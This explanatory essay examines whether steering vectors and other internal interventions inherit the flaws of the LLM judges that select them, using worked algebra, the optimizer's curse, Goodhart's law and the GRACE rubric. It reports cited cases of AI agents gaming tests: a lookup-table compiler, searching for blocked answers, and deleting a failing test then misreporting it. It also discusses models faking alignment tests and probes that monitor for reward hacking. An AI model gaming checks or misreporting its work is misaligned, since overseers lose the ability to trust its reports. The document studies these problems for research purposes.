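# Can interventions on model internals inherit the flaws of the grader that selected them?

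## Background: how internal interventions are made and chosen

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior by editing the numbers it computes while it runs. It leaves the weights, the parameters set during training, unchanged. Other internal interventions switch off single learned features or cut connections between a model's components. Theory rarely determines the details of an intervention in advance, so researchers try many versions, score each one automatically and keep the one that scores highest.

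The scores contain errors. A model trained to maximise a faulty score often learns the faults along with the task, a problem AI researchers have studied for years. It is less obvious that an edit chosen using a faulty score would inherit them, because picking the highest-scoring edit from a list is a much weaker form of optimisation than training.

### Activations, directions and probes

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a list of numbers for the token, called the activation, which contains several thousand numbers in a mid-sized model. An activation is also a point in a space with one dimension per number, and a direction in that space may represent a concept or a behaviour. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) describes this assumption, known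 as the linear representation hypothesis, as the idea that concepts such as honesty or toxicity correspond to approximately straight directions.

The most common way to find a direction is the difference in means. Researchers collect pairs of responses, one showing the behaviour and one not, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other.

Suppose a toy model has three numbers per activation, which average (4, 1, 5) over warm replies and (1, 1, 1) over cold ones. The difference is (3, 0, 4), which has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives a direction of length one, v = (0.6, 0, 0.8). The middle entry is zero because the two averages are equal there. Partway through a new reply, the model's activation is h = (1, 2, 3). Multiplying h and v entry by entry and adding the results gives how far h lies along v: 0.6 × 1 + 0 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 3. Steering replaces h with h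 + αv, where α is the steering coefficient. With α = 2, the activation becomes (2.2, 2, 4.6), which lies 5 units along v instead of 3, and the later layers compute from this edited activation.

Adding the same amount at every token shifts each activation equally, regardless of where it already lies along the direction. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, also cap activations along a direction. If p is the position along v and τ is a chosen limit, the cap subtracts max(0, p − τ)v. With τ = 1, the toy activation moves back to (−0.2, 2, 1.4), while activations at or below the limit are unchanged.

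A probe is a small classifier on activations that uses a value such as p without editing anything. For example, a probe could output "warm" whenever p exceeds 4. Meek and colleagues use a probe to detect cheating on coding tasks. Their probe serves as a monitor, which is a grader that flags bad behaviour during training or use.

### Features and circuits

Difference in means requires the researcher to choose a behaviour in advance, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. An SAE is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary that it learns. Each dictionary entry is an SAE feature, with its own direction and a level of activity on each token. Researchers usually guess what a feature means from the passages where it is most active, then test the guess by turning the feature up or down.

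This guess can be wrong. Researchers writing on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where the AI company Anthropic publishes interpretability work, compared three features on a prompt whose answer was "blue". The first looked blue-related from its top passages, but its effects further down the network suggested that it concerned red, green and blue as a group. The second was a general colour feature. The third concerned naming the colour blue, and it was the only one that changed the answer when inhibited, from "blue" to "red". To test whether their method worked at scale, the researchers asked a model to rank features by how likely each was to affect the answer in this way.

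Researchers automate this because of scale. An SAE works on one token position at a time, and another post on the Transformer Circuits Thread reports that even a short transcript produces thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or exact wording. Researchers therefore have to narrow the list with a numerical score before a person looks at it. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe one such filter from earlier work at OpenAI, which compares a model before and after a problematic round of training and keeps the features whose activations differ most.

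A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that is thought to carry out a task. Researchers usually find one by disabling pieces of the model and seeing which ones the task depends on. The connections are called edges, and the components can be SAE features. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* recounts a case from *Sparse Feature Circuits*, in which Marks and colleagues found features for gender in a classifier that had generalised wrongly. Holding those features at their average activation corrected the classifier.

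### The selection pipeline

The procedure is to build candidate interventions, apply each one, score the outputs, and keep the best. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, ran a standard version on three open models of eight or nine billion parameters. For each of five behaviours, including sycophancy and hallucination, they built a difference-in-means vector at each of 22 layers from 300 training examples. They added each vector at five strengths, which made 110 steered runs per behaviour and model, and scored each run by its accuracy on 50 multiple-choice validation questions. They then tested the best combination of layer and strength on 50 questions they had not used to choose it. For hallucination in Gemma-2-9B, that combination raised test accuracy from 0.32 without steering to 0.96.

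Free text has no answer key, so researchers often score it with an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade text against a rubric. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of steering settings as an optimisation problem. For a concept c, it defines a utility U(ℓ, α) between 0 and 100 for steering at layer ℓ with coefficient α, and the goal is to find the pair that maximises this utility. In each trial, the steered model generates text and a judge scores it. Testing every pair would take too many trials, so a search program uses the results so far to propose the next pair, normally for 50 trials. The judge's scores are the program's only information about the concept.

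Some graders don't use steered text. Hundia and colleagues also ranked layers by how cleanly the two groups of training activations separate along the vector, measured as the distance between the group averages divided by the typical spread within a group. Trying only the three top-ranked layers took 15 runs instead of 110 and recovered a median of 97% of the best available improvement. Meek and colleagues similarly chose the layer where a probe best distinguished sentences in which the model hacks from sentences in which it declines to hack. An LLM judge had labeled those sentences. Against a set of human labels for hacking, the judge had an F1 score of 0.784, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. The judge's labels were also used to build the direction, so a grader had already influenced this pipeline before any candidates were compared.

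| What the grader settles | Typical candidates | Typical score |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Vectors from different prompts, labels or construction methods | Judge's rating of steered text |
| Layer | Every layer, or every few layers | Test accuracy, judge's rating, or separation of labelled activations |
| Coefficient or cap | A handful of preset values | Judge's rating of the behaviour and of coherence |
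| SAE feature | Thousands of dictionary entries | Difference in activation, or a model's ranking |
| Circuit edges | Every connection between components | Change in task performance when the edge is disabled |

A real project involves more choices than the table lists. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* counts 14 adjustable choices in making and applying a steering vector. The coefficient, which sets the steering strength, gets the most attention because results depend heavily on it. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) cites several papers that found steering fragile and highly sensitive to strength. According to *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), the most common practice is to try a fixed set of values and keep the one whose outputs people or language models rate highest, but even an exhaustive search may pick a value that fails on new prompts.

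### Graders, proxies and reward hacking

A grader is whatever assigns the score, such as an LLM judge, a test suite, a probe or a benchmark metric. The score is a proxy for the target, which is the property the researcher cares about. In the multiple-choice experiments, the proxy is picking the letter that goes with a behaviour, and the target is behaving that way in conversation. A model can do one without the other, and Hundia and colleagues cite earlier work in which vectors built from multiple-choice answers transferred only weakly to free text.

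Reward hacking, or specification gaming, means raising the proxy without achieving the target. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes it as behaviour that scores highly without solving the task in the intended way. The clearest cases are in coding, because the proxy there is usually a set of automated tests.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, each with a visible test suite and a hidden one. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests combine those features without adding new requirements, so a program that meets the specification should pass both. One task was to write a C compiler. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table, and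 submitted a program that looked up the answers. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

This case is useful here because the lookup table beat a real solution through selection by score, with no change to any weights. Codex was working inside AIDE, a search program that keeps many drafts and develops the highest-scoring ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. AIDE chose the lookup table instead because it scored higher on the visible tests.

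Deliberate exploits of this sort were rare in SpecBench. More often, the agent wrote code that handled each feature separately and broke when a query needed several at once. One SQL database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to optimising against checks that test one feature at a time, and do not count it as deliberate hacking.

The behaviour has persisted in newer systems, at varying rates. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) blocked access to the answers to hard coding problems and found that nearly every frontier model tested still searched for them, in the project's history or elsewhere on the disk. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. One agent deleted a failing test and then said it had converted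 the tests. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

### Three meanings of the question

The question of whether an internal intervention inherits its grader's flaws can mean three things, and evidence for one may provide little support for the others.

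The winning score may overstate how well the vector works. With 50 validation questions, one lucky answer raises a candidate's score by two percentage points, and the best of 110 candidates has probably had some luck. Its score will tend to fall on fresh questions, though the vector may still be good.

The chosen intervention may also produce what the grader wrongly rewards. Suppose an LLM judge is meant to score honesty but gives extra marks for hedging. Some candidate directions will make the model more honest, some will make it hedge, and most will do a little of each, so picking the highest-scoring direction favours hedging. This is an inherited flaw in the strict sense. Testing on new questions with the same judge will not expose it, because the judge will still reward hedging. Exposing it requires a held-out grader that played no part in the selection and does not share the error.

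Meek and colleagues measured a milder, related effect. Their judge's instructions for labelling a "decline" singled out moments when the model rejects a hack and submits its failing solution, which tend to come just before the model acts. The resulting direction partly reflected that timing. Its cosine similarity with a separate direction for "about to act" was −0.24, where 0 would mean unrelated and −1 exactly opposite. Steering away from hacking therefore also pushes the model somewhat towards finishing the task. This modest overlap came from the labels, not from choosing between candidates.

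Last, a probe's reading can become part of the reward in training. The model's weights can then shift until the reading looks good while the bad behaviour continues in another form. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows this pattern with a monitor that reads text. Its toy environment rewarded a small model for padding its answers with intensifiers, and the monitor penalised "actually", "exactly" and "quite" but missed "indeed". The model settled on "indeed", telling its questioner, for example, that a banana is indeed yellow. A monitor that reads activations might do better or worse, and finding out would require experiments on such monitors.

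A fixed vector, by contrast, is a list of numbers added to a model's activations, and it cannot try to please a grader. Its score can be inflated, or it can inherit a flaw from the grader, without any scheming by the model or the researcher. Choosing among many candidates with some error in the scoring can inflate the winner's score. For the winner to inherit a flaw, the error must also be consistent. The lookup-table compiler is therefore an imperfect analogy, because it was written by an agent that could see the tests. The SQL database is a closer one, because each piece did what its own test checked, but no test checked the pieces together.

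## How choosing by an imperfect score passes on its errors

Some simple algebra shows how much of a grader's error reaches the winning candidate. Write each candidate's score as

U = V + bS + noise

where V is the candidate's effect on the target, S measures how strongly it produces a surface trait that the grader wrongly rewards, and b is the number of points the grader gives for each unit of that trait. The noise is whatever would change if the same grader scored the same candidate on different questions. For the honesty judge that rewards hedging, V is the gain in honesty and S is the gain in hedging.

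### A worked example

Suppose V and S are independent across 50 candidates, and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose also that b = 1 and, for now, that there is no noise. The variances of independent quantities add, so U has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.414. The highest of 50 draws from a bell curve is, on average, 2.249 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected score is 2.249 × 1.414, or about 3.18.

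Honesty and hedging vary equally and have equal weight, so on average each contributes half of the winning score. The winner's true effect on honesty is therefore only about 1.59 standard deviations, and it raises hedging by about the same amount. A candidate picked at random would average zero on both, so the extra hedging comes entirely from the selection.

Choosing by this score still helps. A perfect grader would have picked a candidate with an expected honesty gain of 2.25, so choosing with the biased judge achieves 71% of the available gain, along with unwanted hedging. With b = 2, the winner's expected honesty falls to 1.01 and its expected hedging rises to 2.01. In general, a winner with score U has an expected V of U/(1 + b²) and an expected S of bU/(1 + b²). Adding candidates doesn't change these proportions. With b = 1 and 10,000 candidates instead of 50, honesty and hedging would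 both rise from 1.59 to 2.72.

Selection can also do harm from the start if the surface trait is negatively correlated with the target. For example, if the judge gives two points per unit of confident tone, and confident tone has a correlation of −0.6 with honesty, the highest-scoring of 50 candidates would be, on average, 0.28 standard deviations less honest than a randomly chosen one.

### What fresh questions can correct

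Ratings also depend partly on which questions happen to be in the validation set. If we represent this by adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the hedging example with b = 1, the winner's expected score rises to 3.90, with honesty, hedging and luck each contributing 1.30. The result of a retest depends on the grader.

| Score of the winner | What it includes | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
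| Original selection score | Honesty, hedging and luck | 3.90 |
| Same judge, fresh questions | Honesty and hedging | 2.60 |
| Second judge that also rewards hedging | Honesty and hedging | 2.60 |
| Judge that ignores hedging | Honesty | 1.30 |

The score dropped from 3.90 to 2.60 and a second judge agreed on 2.60, but that agreement doesn't settle the matter, because half of the 2.60 is hedging. Wahi (2026) warns in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a whole panel of judges can share a preference for long answers or familiar phrasing, so adding more judges doesn't guarantee a fix.

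With enough validation questions per candidate, the noise disappears, and the winner again has 1.59 of honesty and 1.59 of hedging, up from 1.30 of each. A larger validation set therefore selects a more honest candidate, but because the judge is biased, that candidate also hedges more.

The overstatement caused by noise is called the optimizer's curse, a name from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). It arises even when every estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best option's, which averages zero because the estimates are unbiased.

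If all the options are equally good, the expected overestimate is 0.85 standard deviations of the noise with three options and 1.54 with ten. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives about two for 30 options, and the 2.25 used above is for 50. The overestimate is largest when the options are equal, because a clearly better option would win without luck. Smith and Winkler also note that it shrinks when errors are positively correlated. This probably applies to most steering sweeps, because the same vector tends to get similar scores at neighbouring layers or strengths.

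The curse affects the forecast more than the choice. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, explains that the optimiser isn't necessarily making bad decisions, but the naive estimate of their value is too high. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation, which pulls high scores back towards the average. In the noisy example, dividing the winner's 3.90 by three gives the correct 1.30. But to know that three is right, a researcher must know how much of the spread in scores comes from noise and how much from hedging, and rescoring the candidates on new questions reveals only the noise.

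### Goodhart's law and the effect of searching harder

In the examples so far, searching harder never turns a helpful selection into a harmful one, but with a real grader it might. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

The worked example shows *regressional* Goodhart, in which choosing a high score also chooses whatever makes the score differ from the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates it with a team that drafts basketball players on height alone. Manheim and Garrabrant include a version in which the metric depends on the goal plus another cause that the researcher ignored. The honesty-and-hedging score has this form when b = 1.

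In *extremal* Goodhart, selection favors cases so extreme that the usual relationship between score and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for. Similarly, a judge that researchers have checked on ordinary replies could mis-score the strange text that a very large steering coefficient produces.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes on something that correlates with the goal but does not cause it. Knowing the answer tends to make a reply both correct and confident, so confident wording predicts correctness in ordinary text. Steering a model towards confident wording would raise a score that relies on this pattern, but it would not add to the model's knowledge. This matters for steering because researchers often find directions by correlation, from labelled activations, and then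 intervene with them.

*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals. A fixed vector has no goals, but an AI agent used to search for vectors might.

The harm from these errors also depends on how often very large ones occur. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove this in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, where the error is the gap between the measure and the goal. If the distribution of that gap has a long tail, pushing the measure higher can work against the goal.

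Suppose that, in the noise-free example, each candidate also has a 2% chance of triggering a fault in the grader that adds ten points to its score. The chance that at least one candidate triggers the fault is about 10% with five candidates and 64% with 50. When one does, it almost always wins, regardless of its honesty. The winner's expected honesty falls from 0.74 with five candidates to 0.70 with 50, so searching ten times as many candidates gives a slightly worse result.

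Some pipelines use two imperfect graders in sequence, for instance by discarding incoherent steered text and ranking the rest. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) analyses this arrangement for ordinary model responses, with a safety filter applied before the responses are ranked by a reward score. The filter wrongly accepts some unsafe responses, and errors in the reward score then influence which accepted response is selected.

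### Overoptimisation curves

The best-known measurements of a reversal come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used models from the GPT-3 series. The paper studied reward models, networks that predict which of two responses a person would prefer. Because human labels are expensive, a large reward model supplied the "gold" score in place of people, and smaller reward models trained on its preferences served as proxies.

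The researchers then optimised against the proxies using either reinforcement learning, which changed the model's weights, or best-of-n sampling, which drew n responses and kept the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell.

For best-of-n, the gold score followed R = d(α − βd), where d measures how far selection has shifted the model's responses from their original distribution, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = α/(2β). The shift grows slowly with n, following d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n), and is 1.71 for 50 samples and 3.16 for 60,000. Gao and colleagues also derived the regressional split used in the worked example and noted that it can't produce a decline by itself. They attributed the decline mainly to extremal error, as responses moved outside the range the proxy was trained on.

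Later work found the pattern elsewhere but also showed that it isn't universal. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similar degradation in direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on preferences without a separate reward model. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that under best-of-n the true reward can change direction at most once as n grows. It may rise and then fall, but it may also only rise, only fall, or fall and then rise.

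Khalaf and colleagues also tested a softer rule that favours high scores without always taking the highest. In an experiment where the proxy was wrong only about the top 5% of responses, the tuned soft rule achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n from around 50 samples upward. Tuning the rule required some true scores, which a researcher with a single biased judge doesn't have.

Wahi's five-output example shows why the shape varies. The outputs have fixed probabilities and known true rewards, which average 0.31 without selection. In one version, the grader overrates two rare, poor outputs. The average true reward under best-of-n then peaks at 0.68 with eight draws, falls to about 0.40 by 50 draws, and approaches 0.10 as the number of draws grows without limit. In the other, the grader overrates the most common output, which is worthless, and selection lowers the true reward from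 the start. The number of draws that can be taken before selection starts to lower the true reward therefore depends on where the grader's errors lie, which researchers rarely know in advance.

### Choosing with a test and training against it

Some alignment researchers argue that using a test to choose between models is different in kind from training a model to pass it. Suppose 10% of the models a developer might train would be aligned, meaning they would have the goals the developer intended. The developer has a test that is right 90% of the time for both aligned and misaligned models. Out of 100 models, nine of the ten aligned ones pass, and so do nine of the 90 misaligned ones. If the developer keeps training new models until one passes, that model has a 50% chance of being aligned.

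Now suppose the developer also penalizes the model during training for failing the test, and a tiny change in the weights is enough to make a misaligned model pass. Training will probably make that change. Misaligned models are then as likely to pass as aligned ones, so passing is no evidence of alignment and the chance stays at 10%.

The same argument includes the analogy of someone who wants to give £1 million to a French speaker. If they stop passers-by and ask them to translate a sentence into French, they will probably find a French speaker. If they instead put up a poster offering the money to anyone who can say that sentence in French, they will probably get someone who has just looked up the translation.

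The main objection is that real tests may be much weaker, and aligned models much rarer, than the calculation assumes. If 1% of models are aligned and an aligned model is only twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one, passing raises the chance that a model is aligned from 1% to about 2%. The calculation also treats every model as an independent attempt. If one team's ideas tend to succeed or fail together, each failed model is evidence that the base rate was lower than the team assumed.

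A published reply disputes the conclusion that a developer should always keep the test out of training. The odds that a passing model is aligned equal the base odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely an aligned model is to pass as a misaligned one. Training on the test usually lowers this ratio, but it may also produce more aligned models. Suppose 10% of models are aligned without such training, and using the test only for selection raises the share to 50% among models that pass. If training on the test makes it worthless, with a ratio of one, but raises the share of aligned models to 60%, then a passing model has a 60% chance of being aligned and training is better. If training raises the share only to 30%, selection is better.

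The reply suggests that it is better to train on a proxy early in training than late, because a weak model is less able to fake the test and its values may not yet have settled. In the original example only 18% of models pass, so finding one that passes would take between five and six full training runs on average, which a developer may be unable to afford. The reply recommends using a good test on throwaway runs to learn which training methods to abandon.

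### Where steering falls between the two

A sweep over a few layers and strengths is close to the selection case. The researcher fixes the list of candidates before the grader scores them, so the grader's errors can only affect which candidate on the list is chosen. The base rate, which is the share of candidates that really do what the researcher wants, may be fairly high for difference-in-means vectors because they are computed from examples of the behaviour.

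Gradient search starts with one direction and repeatedly adjusts all of its numbers in whatever way raises the score fastest, instead of choosing from a list. Suppose an activation contains 4,096 numbers, and the score rises equally along one direction for honesty and a perpendicular one for hedging. A random direction of length one typically extends about 1/64 along each (64 is the square root of 4,096). The best of 50 random directions extends about 1.59/64, or 0.025, along each. Gradient search ends up midway between the honesty and hedging directions, extending 0.71 along each, which is 28 times as far as the best random direction.

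With such a simple score, gradient search is a stronger version of selection. Real graders respond to text in far more complicated ways, and a search that can adjust thousands of numbers may find a combination that triggers an error no candidate on a researcher's list would have triggered. Such a combination resembles the tiny change in weights that turns a failed test into a pass.

Many projects fall between selecting from a fixed list and training. Robertson and colleagues used a search program that chose each new trial based on earlier scores, as training does, but it could adjust only the layer and the coefficient. A researcher who rebuilds the candidate vectors after every disappointing round also adapts to the grader, but more slowly. Ranking thousands of SAE features is still selection from a fixed list, though a long list is more likely to include a candidate that triggers a rare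 fault in the grader.

The method does not determine the risk by itself either. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning shifted the model much further than best-of-n did. But at equal proxy scores, the two methods' gold scores looked similar, and reinforcement learning's gold score peaked higher. Wahi likewise constructs a case in which the policies that stay closer to the original model exploit the grader more, because they move towards the grader's error while the others move away from it.

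### Optimisers attached to biased judges

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes systems in which language models repeatedly rewrote prompts to raise an automated score. The systems ran for several months on legal and commercial documents and on code-quality ratings. Wahi recorded eleven kinds of evaluation failure, several of which correspond closely to terms in the score equation.

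In the clearest case of a surface trait, a judge compared an agent's reasoning with a reference explanation. The optimiser rewrote the agent's prompt so that every explanation opened with boilerplate full of words the judge scored highly. The pass rate for reasoning (S) rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in finding defects (V) didn't change.

In another case, the selected change made the system worse at its task. A software bug had reversed some of the reference labels, so the agent lost marks for correctly reporting missing tax clauses. The optimiser then raised the score by deleting the tax rules from the agent's prompt.

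Choosing a prompt on a small sample produced an overstated score. Wahi's team tuned a judge's prompt on 15 code directories until its ratings exactly matched the reference ratings 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 directories, the same prompt matched 51.9% of the time.

The rare, large fault also occurred when an optimiser trying to improve a judge that rated code from 1 to 5 replaced the whole scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped producing ratings, and the software that read its output silently filled in a 3 for everything. A constant 3 happened to be closer to the human average than the original judge's ratings, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the selection step promoted the placeholder. A person found the problem in an audit.

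Four rounds of rewriting the judge's rubric, with tighter definitions and explicit caps for known defects, left exact agreement at or below its starting level of 46.3%. Making the judge write its reasons before its score, with the rubric unchanged, raised agreement to 51.9%.

Most optimisation rounds had no such failure. In the largest suite, with 100 contract cases, one round raised the pass rate by 11.1 percentage points on the cases used for tuning and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Wahi treats this as good evidence that the improvement generalised. The similar gains make luck and memorised cases less likely explanations, but an LLM judge scored both groups, so a preference the judge applied to every case could have raised both pass rates equally.

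The study is a field report and can't show how common these failures are. Most suites had fewer than 20 cases, each pass rate came from a single run, and every model belonged to one proprietary family. For 39 of the 54 code directories, the reference ratings came from a model that Wahi's team had calibrated against human experts.

The optimisers also edited prompts rather than activations. They could read about failures and write new text in response, which a sweep over layers and coefficients can't do, so the vocabulary trick is weak evidence about steering. The empty-rubric failure is more relevant because it needed only one broken candidate, a default score that happened to look good, and a rule that kept the candidate with the best score. A steering sweep could easily have all three.

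## Steering directions chosen by a language-model judge

Robertson and colleagues ran their search over layers and strengths as part of GRACE, a procedure for building and tuning steering vectors that they published in May 2026. The paper includes the LLM judge's full instructions and lists the winning settings, so readers can work out what the instructions reward and what they leave out.

### How GRACE picks a vector

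The study covers 20 concepts, including "professional", "humorous", "sycophantic" and "Golden Gate-centric", which means bringing up the San Francisco bridge whatever the topic. For each concept, a person writes a short definition, and GPT-5 turns it into five pairs of opposing instructions, 100 questions for building the vectors and another 100 for evaluating them. Running each pair on each vector-building question gives 500 activation differences at each layer. Averaging these gives each layer its own vector, so choosing a layer also means choosing a direction.

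The search can combine any layer with nine strengths, from 0.5 to 4.5. Gemma 3 27B, one of the three models in the study, has 63 layers by the paper's count and therefore 567 combinations, of which 50 trials can cover at most 9%. In each trial the steered model answers all 100 evaluation questions. The judge, a smaller Gemma 3 model with 12 billion parameters, gives every answer a concept score and a coherence score, each from 0 to 100. The search program then receives

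U = ½ × (concept score + coherence score)

averaged over the 100 questions. A perfectly coherent answer with no trace of the concept earns 50, so 50 is roughly the score for doing nothing. The best setting for "evil" on Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, scored 55.3. The formula also lets one score pay for the other: 100 for concept and 60 for coherence is worth as much as 80 for each.

Robertson and colleagues call the evaluation questions held out, and none of them were used to build the vectors. But the search receives the average score on these questions after every trial and uses it to choose the winner, so the winning utility may be partly luck. They recognise this problem when they measure prompting, where they put each of the five concept-inducing instructions into the prompt of the unsteered model. They describe the best of the five as an optimistic upper bound, because it was selected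 by its score on the evaluation questions, and use the average of the five as their baseline.

For sycophancy on Gemma 3 27B, steering's advantage over prompting depends on whether it is compared with the average prompt or the best one. The best steering setting scored 84.8, about seven points above the average prompt (77.6) and about one point above the best prompt (83.9). The steering setting was also selected from a much larger search than the best prompt was.

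One result suggests that the judge's scores track something real in the model. Robertson and colleagues also ranked the layers without a judge, by how closely the 500 activation differences agreed in direction just before the model began its answer. Restricting the search to the 15 top-ranked layers cut the average number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best score from 13.7 to 8.2, and changed the best score by only 0.16 points on average. Scores that reflected only the judge's quirks would be unlikely to peak at those layers. However, the ranking gives no information about steering strength, which the search still sets by the judge's scores alone.

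### What the coherence rubric lets through

The coherence prompt instructs the judge to rate how coherent the answer is in the context of the question. It specifies that "you shouldn't judge whether the answer is correct or logical" and that a completely incorrect answer could still receive 100. The concept prompt tells the judge to consider only the concept, so neither half of the utility measures whether the answer is true.

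Suppose one setting for "professional" scores 85 for concept and 90 for coherence, while a stronger setting scores 93 and 88. Their utilities are 87.5 and 90.5, so the search chooses the stronger setting even if it lowers the share of factually correct answers from 80% to 60%.

The instruction makes sense for one of the 20 concepts, "hallucinating", which means inventing facts or citations and presenting them confidently. A judge that treated every falsehood as incoherence could not measure how well a vector produces hallucination. But the same prompt also grades the other 19 concepts, and for most of them, invented facts would mean the vector had damaged the output.

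The scores for "hallucinating" show that the judge deducts few coherence points for fabrication. When a prompt told Gemma 3 27B to hallucinate, its answers averaged 92.9 for concept and 86.3 for coherence. They scored higher for coherence than the answers for 12 of the other 19 concepts, including humour (81.4) and nautical language (84.8). The best steering setting for hallucination had a utility of 91.3, which requires a coherence score of at least 82.6 even if the concept score was 100. A vector meant for another concept could presumably cause similar fabrications as a side effect and lose few points for them.

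The judge gave much lower coherence scores to answers with other faults. Answers prompted to be self-deprecating averaged 48.4, and those prompted to be apathetic averaged 45.5. A search guided by these scores would avoid a setting that made the model apologise constantly, but might accept one that made it invent sources. This is partly because the rubric describes an answer scoring 100 as having "no hallucinations" but then instructs the judge to ignore correctness.

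At first the judge also scored relevance, meaning whether the response answered the question. Robertson and colleagues dropped this score because it rose and fell with coherence at the settings the search selected, and because leaving it out did not change the ranking of interventions.

The concept score has a different weakness, which is that its rubric comes from the same written definition used to produce the instructions for building the vector. The definition of sycophancy begins with praise and agreement and only later mentions giving up factual accuracy to please the user. A vector that made the model add compliments while still correcting the user's mistakes might satisfy much of that definition. Replacing the judge would not expose the problem, because the new judge would apply the same definition.

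### Three judges with one rubric

Robertson and colleagues had two other judges, GPT-4.1 mini and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, rescore answers that Gemma 3 27B had already produced in a coarser sweep. The sweep contained 39 steered settings per concept, and the check covered 88,000 responses, including the prompted answers.

The judges differed widely on how much of each concept they found. The mean concept score was 59.2 from the Gemma judge, 47.7 from GPT-4.1 mini and 40.1 from Nova 2 Lite. Such a gap doesn't change which setting scores highest if a strict judge marks every setting down equally. That was largely the case, as the correlation between any two judges' concept scores across settings was between 0.82 and 0.94.

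All three judges chose the same best setting for 9 of the 20 concepts. Two agreed on 7 more, and all three differed on the remaining 4. Three judges picking at random from 39 settings would all agree about once in 1,500 tries, so this is strong evidence that the scores do not depend mainly on one model's peculiarities. For the 11 concepts without full agreement, the selected setting depended on the judge, but the judges' choices had similar scores. The judges also mostly agreed on which concepts were hard to steer.

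However, all three judges received the same instructions, which told them to overlook incorrect answers, so the re-scoring could not reveal what they missed as a result.

The check also covered few of the settings that GRACE selected. The coarse sweep used only strengths of 1, 2 and 3 and only the standard vector, which is the average of the 500 differences. GRACE has two other ways of building a vector. One rescales the differences before averaging, and the other discards instruction pairs that are inconsistent with the rest. In the paper's list of best settings for Gemma 3 27B, 15 of the 20 concepts use one of these alternatives, and 8 use a strength above 3. Only the best setting for self-deprecation combines the standard vector with a strength from the sweep. The re-scoring also multiplied the concept and coherence scores instead of averaging them, which would favour a setting with 80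 for each over one with 100 and 60, although both average 80.

High strengths are where a second opinion would be most useful, because Robertson and colleagues saw text degenerate at high coefficients for most concepts.

### Errors that judges share

Judges from different companies make some of the same mistakes. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven models as judges by changing the framing of an answer while keeping its content fixed. They took 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks, made favourable and unfavourable versions of each answer for seven kinds of cue, and asked the judges for scores from 1 to 10.

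Unfavourable cues lowered the average score that each judge gave. The drop ranged from 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 to 0.94 for Qwen3-14B, and was 0.87 for Gemma 3 12B, the model that guides GRACE. Averaging the scores of all seven judges would still leave a penalty of about 0.69 points for framing unrelated to quality.

Favourable cues had weaker and less predictable effects. On Llama 3.1 8B, for which the paper gives full results, a note claiming that the response had been carefully revised raised scores on all nine benchmarks, by 0.78 points on average. A note that 92% of reviewers had found the answer helpful lowered scores by 0.46 points, while a note that 87% had found it unhelpful lowered them by 1.56.

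A steering vector is unlikely to make a model invent reviewer statistics, but it could easily change the model's style. As a judge, Llama 3.1 8B gave about 0.16 extra points for a few added explanatory phrases and 0.17 for a few scholarly terms, each equivalent to roughly two points on a 100-point scale. A claim that the answer had been carefully revised would be worth nearly nine points on that scale, more than the gap between many good settings in a search. A vector could plausibly lead a model to make that claim about its own answers.

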